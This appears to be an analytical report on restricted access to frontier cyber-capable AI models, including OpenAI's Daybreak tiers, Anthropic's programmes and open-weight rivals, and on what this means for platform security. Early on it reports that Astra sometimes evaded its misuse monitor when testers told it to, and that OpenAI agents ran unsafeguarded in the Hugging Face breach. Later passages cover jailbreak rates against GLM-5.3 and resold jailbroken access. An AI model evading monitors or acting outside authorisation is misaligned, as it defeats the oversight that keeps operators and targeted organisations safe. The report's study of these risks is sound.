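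OpenAI watches for harmful behaviour by the model as well as by the user. *Safety overview* (2026) describes a monitor that covers all tool use by the released version of Astra. It checks the model's reasoning and actions, and stops anything that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT or Codex user may then be able to review the action, but a task ends if it is running through the API, the service that lets other companies' software use the model. The monitor is meant for stray agents like those at Hugging Face, and it mainly inconveniences people who leave agents to work unattended. The protection is incomplete, since Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to try.

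Some users can get past part of these restrictions by passing identity checks. An applicant to Daybreak may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and their planned work. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, and how much they could contribute to security in general. It excludes anyone under 18. To get in this way, a criminal would have to give a real name, steal someone's identity or break into an approved company. Independent researchers without a well-known employer may find it harder to make their case.

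Tiered access gives verified users different permissions, so approval for one kind of work doesn't cover everything. This limits the damage from a dishonest applicant or a stolen account, but it also means the model refuses some requests from honest people in the lower tier.

Restricted release is the strictest layer, because people outside the chosen organisations can't send the model any requests. The chosen organisations also face extra conditions. For example, GPT-6 Cyber customers have to register the internet addresses they will send API requests from, so a stolen access key shouldn't work from anywhere else.

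### Daybreak at the end of November 2026

OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models had often refused defenders' requests. Blue is for work such as sorting vulnerability reports, reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. Red also covers developing exploits and authorised penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission.

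The table shows what OpenAI allowed on 30 November.

| Models | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Normal refusals | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Reduced refusals |
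| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue approval no longer guarantees advanced cyber access to OpenAI's newest models. On 1 September OpenAI planned to give this access for Astra to a group of testers first and to Blue users afterwards. Three months later, Blue approval alone still wasn't enough to get it. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI ruled out advanced cyber access even for Blue users inside Red organisations.

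This matters most to individuals, who can apply only for Blue. They have to do their security work with older or lighter models, or accept normal refusals from the best ones. With a few exceptions, only organisations can get Red, and paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Approval takes effect only when an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, each user must also turn on a setting that is off by default. Organisations can't use Daybreak in products for their own customers, because people OpenAI hasn't checked would then get fewer refusals. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI counted "thousands" of security professionals in the programme.

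Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program, for security professionals whose legitimate work the company's safeguards would otherwise block. Verification relaxes the restrictions on a model already on sale, whereas Glasswing gave partner organisations a model that nobody else could buy.

### What governments decide

Governments take part in these decisions as testers, advisers and customers. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities, and the UK's AISI has published results for both Astra models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company takes feedback from the US government and the European Commission, where appropriate, when it assesses which capabilities could cause severe harm.

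Government customers can apply for Daybreak through their own route. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to look for vulnerabilities in civilian infrastructure.

Under the published Daybreak rules, OpenAI reviews the applications and decides which to accept. The rules don't give any government a vote on who else gets access. Officials may well have influence in private, especially now that US agencies have been told to measure frontier models in secret.

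### One request from three people

If someone asks an OpenAI model to find a way past a social platform's login system and prove that it works, the model's response should depend on who is asking and whether they have the platform's permission.

An anonymous user with an ordinary ChatGPT account gets normal refusals. The model can still explain how secure logins work, review the user's own code and suggest improvements. It should refuse to attack the platform's live login page or write an exploit for it, and if it doesn't, a cyber classifier may intervene. Further attempts could lead OpenAI to treat the account as higher risk. OpenAI doesn't need to know whether the user is a criminal or just curious, because its policy prohibits unauthorised testing either way.

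A verified security researcher with Blue access gets more help, but only on systems the researcher owns or has explicit permission to test. A bug bounty whose rules cover the login system might count as permission, though the Daybreak guidance doesn't address this. GPT-6 Sol could then help the researcher work out whether a suspected flaw is real and how serious it is. It might still refuse to attack the login system or build a working exploit, because OpenAI lists that kind of work under Red. GPT-6.2 Astra would refuse the same requests from the researcher as from the anonymous user.

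The researcher might have a better chance of access as an employee of one of OpenAI's security partners, which can use the restricted models on behalf of clients. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, the partner and the client agree on the limits of the test, and the client never gets direct access to the model.

The platform's own security team has the strongest claim to access, because the company it works for owns the login system. An administrator would apply for Red. If OpenAI approved the application, the team could ask GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-5.6 Cyber to attack the login system and build a working exploit, and could seek separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The team would have to keep this work separate from any OpenAI features the platform offers its users. Safeguards might still block some requests, because Red doesn't remove all of them. If the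 platform were Facebook or Instagram, OpenAI would also be deciding whether to give its strongest cyber tools to Meta, a competitor, and the Daybreak rules don't explain how it would handle that.

The team could also apply for early access to a more packaged service, Daybreak Red Team. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes how its agents read an application's source code, look for possible attack paths and confirm which vulnerabilities are real. Once the platform's engineers have written a fix, the agents can check whether it blocks the exploit. The service seems well suited to finding a missing check like the one in Instagram's recovery tool. But because its agents work in isolated environments, the service would be less useful for learning whether the platform's staff would notice an attack on the live site.

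Red Team also has technical limits on which applications the agents can reach. With ordinary Daybreak access, users are responsible for staying within the scope that OpenAI approved. OpenAI knows who they are and can monitor what they do, but it may have to take their word that they have permission to test the login system.

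## Does restricting access protect a platform?

The argument for keeping a strong model from the public is that a platform's security team can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. This advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and a platform benefits directly only if it is among the defenders given access.

### The argument for a head start

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected other models to catch up before long. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes and installs a fix, so the number of fixes would better measure what the head start achieved.

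A made-up example shows how much the speed of fixing matters. A platform has 40 serious flaws that a new model could find, and its engineers fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. Ten are left after four months, and three or four after seven. If the engineers instead need six months to fix half, about 25 are left after four months and 18 after seven. An attacker may need only one flaw, but finding one takes longer when four are left than when 25 are, which gives the platform's staff more chances to notice the search.

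Social platforms run their service on their own servers, so a fix to their own code can reach every user at once. The makers of browsers and operating systems have to wait for millions of people to install an update.

Restricting access may also slow rival developers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a US official's accusation that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so the training data would have contained few examples of them. That could explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. But the accusation is unproven, and a different Chinese company released a model that was much better at writing exploits the following month.

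### How long the lead lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best models from February. On the simulated networks, it only matched a model from November 2025. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

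AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models' abilities because it made no special effort to improve their performance. They were also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

This comparison didn't cover the jump in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than earlier models. Kimi K3, from July, hadn't made that jump when UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that K3 gained full control with none of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best US models averaged 20. K3 did finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts.

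GLM-5.3 came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic later ran the model on ExploitBench, where it produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On that measure, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months.

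GLM-5.3 is further behind on other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it matches where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

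The estimates probably differ because ExploitBench tests one skill on known flaws, while the others cover more of what an attacker has to do. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think GLM-5.3 is dangerous. Six or seven months seems a better guide than five for an attack on a platform, which takes many steps.

If a lag of four to seven months also applies to GPT-6 Astra, a similar model will become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions on public sale. That reassurance wouldn't apply to an open-weight equivalent, because its users could disable the safeguards themselves.

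Some people doubt that the lead matters much. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He expected more incidents but no sudden change in risk, and GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. He returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after the PHP2Shell flaws and other serious disclosures. He was nervous about his argument but largely stood by it, and conceded that "fine" undersold the disruption for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period.

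A month without a major attack is too short to settle this, since attackers need time to build a harness around a new model and victims need time to notice a breach. Lambert's distinction between more incidents and a new kind of danger is still useful, because more incidents may be manageable for a platform that already deals with attacks every day but not for a small company that has never had a serious one.

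### Fixes that give the flaw away

Security fixes can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, and anyone can study the change to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. The model built a working attack for about $1,000. Just by opening a malicious page, a person could have their files, saved passwords or login cookies stolen. An attacker could then use that person's social media account without finding any flaw in the platform.

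*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, after 12 to 48 hours of work each time. Every attack also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, so the six successes are not independent. A similar attack on later versions would need another way out of the browser's protections. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed.

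A head start can temporarily make this problem worse. If defenders use a restricted model to fix hundreds of flaws, attackers with a weaker model get hundreds of published fixes to study. The Ament experiment suggests that attackers no longer need a model as good as the defenders'. Mozilla and others can reduce the danger by shipping updates sooner after publishing the code.

Defenders can have little time to patch a flaw after it is announced. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*, which draws on the Guardian, cites figures from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, for the PHP2Shell flaws. Attempts to use them reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The article also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer expected people to be able to fix all the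 bugs, and that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, thought there wouldn't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure.

Both men have products to sell to worried companies, but their pessimism is a little more believable because it fits poorly with their employers' main argument for restricting access. A lead can also help even if nobody fixes everything, because a platform can start with the flaws that would expose the most accounts.

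### How attackers get access anyway

Members of a Discord group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, writes that one of them had a connection to a company that worked for Anthropic, and that the group allegedly meant no harm. Her article is an opinion column that quotes no confirmation from Anthropic and dates the access to February, before the announcement. It doesn't establish what the group did with the model, and gives no sign that anyone used it to attack a platform.

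If the account is right, the intruders got in through a supplier, as in the Discord breaches. This risk is hard to avoid because access can leak from any organisation a developer lets in. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of a leak (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. Admitting more defenders, as critics often ask developers to do, therefore also makes it more likely that an attacker gets in.

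Criminals also steal and resell access to commercially available models. According to Help Net Security, Google's November 2026 report describes a network of hijacked computers that used stolen credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. Google calls the underground shops that sell such access "LLM Mixers". They charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens.

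At those prices, 100 million tokens would cost between $10 and $2,500. AISI's attempts of that length cost about $85 with Opus at the advertised price, so the most expensive shops aren't cheaper. The comparison is rough because the shops' prices cover different models and perhaps different kinds of tokens. Customers of the most expensive shops may be paying for anonymity, or for models advertised as jailbroken. Google's findings don't show that the shops sell access to Mythos or to OpenAI's specialised cyber models.

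Many attackers don't need stolen access to a restricted model. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes files that an attacker left on a hijacked server. The attacker used Claude Code to run most of the attacks and OpenAI's Codex to a lesser extent, both of which are on general sale. The hacker whose agents got into more than 100 websites in the autumn also appears to have used Claude Code. Safeguards on public models may have stopped many other attackers, but logs like these can't show how many.

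People can circumvent the safeguards on open-weight models far more reliably than those on closed models. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a stolen account or improve a classifier after an attack, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

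### What refusals cost defenders

During the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, safeguards on frontier models hindered the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's security team wanted a model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The team first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial services, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models the team tried as Claude Opus and Fable.

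The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if Claude had done the analysis.

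The attackers, OpenAI's agents, had run without safeguards, while Hugging Face's own staff couldn't get help with the evidence. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that the staff turned to a Chinese model only after trying American ones. A company whose rules forbid Chinese models might have had to do much more of the work by hand.

Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice. Hugging Face did not conclude that developers should remove their safeguards. For a platform, the advice is an argument for keeping open-weight models available, even though these models also end the defenders' lead.

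One reader who commented on Hugging Face's account thought the big AI companies probably wouldn't save anyone outside the Fortune 500, and wondered whether a small firm could afford the hardware for a good local model. Another replied that four small computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2 for this purpose. Both comments are anonymous, but the first reader has a point, because few organisations got Mythos Preview at first and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red.

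The developers have partly addressed these complaints. OpenAI added Daybreak's Blue tier less than a month after Hugging Face published its account. Blue or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program could help a company with a log full of attack commands, but only if the company had applied before the attack.

The developers can also point out that small firms benefit when large ones find flaws in widely used software such as Firefox. A small platform that can afford a consultant can also hire one of OpenAI's security partners. But hiring a partner helps less with urgent work, and other firms' searches of Firefox won't find a missing check in the platform's own code.

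Delays in access also shorten the lead. Researchers with only Blue approval were still waiting for reduced refusals on Astra nearly three months after its release. If the lead is four to seven months, they had lost roughly 40% to 70% of it, although older models with fewer refusals were available in the meantime.

### What a large platform gains, and what stays exposed

Large and small platforms can both give a model their private code, but someone then has to sort the real flaws it reports from the exaggerated ones. Meta can assign a team to this, while a small social network may have one engineer who also keeps the site running.

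Small platforms probably rely more on standard software, so they benefit more from other people's discoveries but are at greater risk if they install fixes late. They are also closer to the "small, weakly defended" systems that UK AISI and CAISI think Kimi K3 can attack by itself once it has initial access. Restricting the release of Astra does not stop attackers from using models they can already download.

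The table compares how early access to a strong model could help defend against each way into a platform. The entries are judgements based on the earlier breaches, not measurements.

| Way in | Large platform | Small platform |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in its own code | Large gain, with staff to check and fix what the model finds | Some gain, limited by staff time |
| Flaw in shared software | Some gain, if it installs fixes quickly | Gains from others' discoveries, but may install fixes late |
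| Deceived employee | Little gain, and thousands of people to deceive | Little gain, though colleagues may recognise one another's voices |
| Support process | Can look for missing checks before release | Fewer requests, so a person may be able to review each one |
| Outside supplier | Little gain unless the supplier also has access | Little gain, and less power to demand better security |

Early access to a bug-finding model wouldn't have stopped the callers who got into Twitter in 2020. It might have helped Meta find the missing check in Instagram's recovery tool, but Meta didn't need a restricted model for that. Someone had to think of testing the tool before its release, and a company with the best model available can still fail to use it on the right system.

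AI can also help a platform notice an attack that gets past its other defences. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security alerts, and it credits this system with first detecting the July intrusion. Even so, the intruder moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people had reacted more slowly than the software. Software also detected the attack on Perplexity quickly, but that didn't end it.

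The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends measures that don't depend on access to any particular model. Infosecurity Magazine reported that after the Zero Energy results, the centre's Peter Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". He also told them to take systems offline if they can't monitor or update them, to protect administrators' accounts, and to use passkeys, a form of login much harder to phish than a password. Passkeys for staff could have stopped the fake login page at Twitter from working, and shutting down old servers would have closed the attacker's way into Double Counter. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new.
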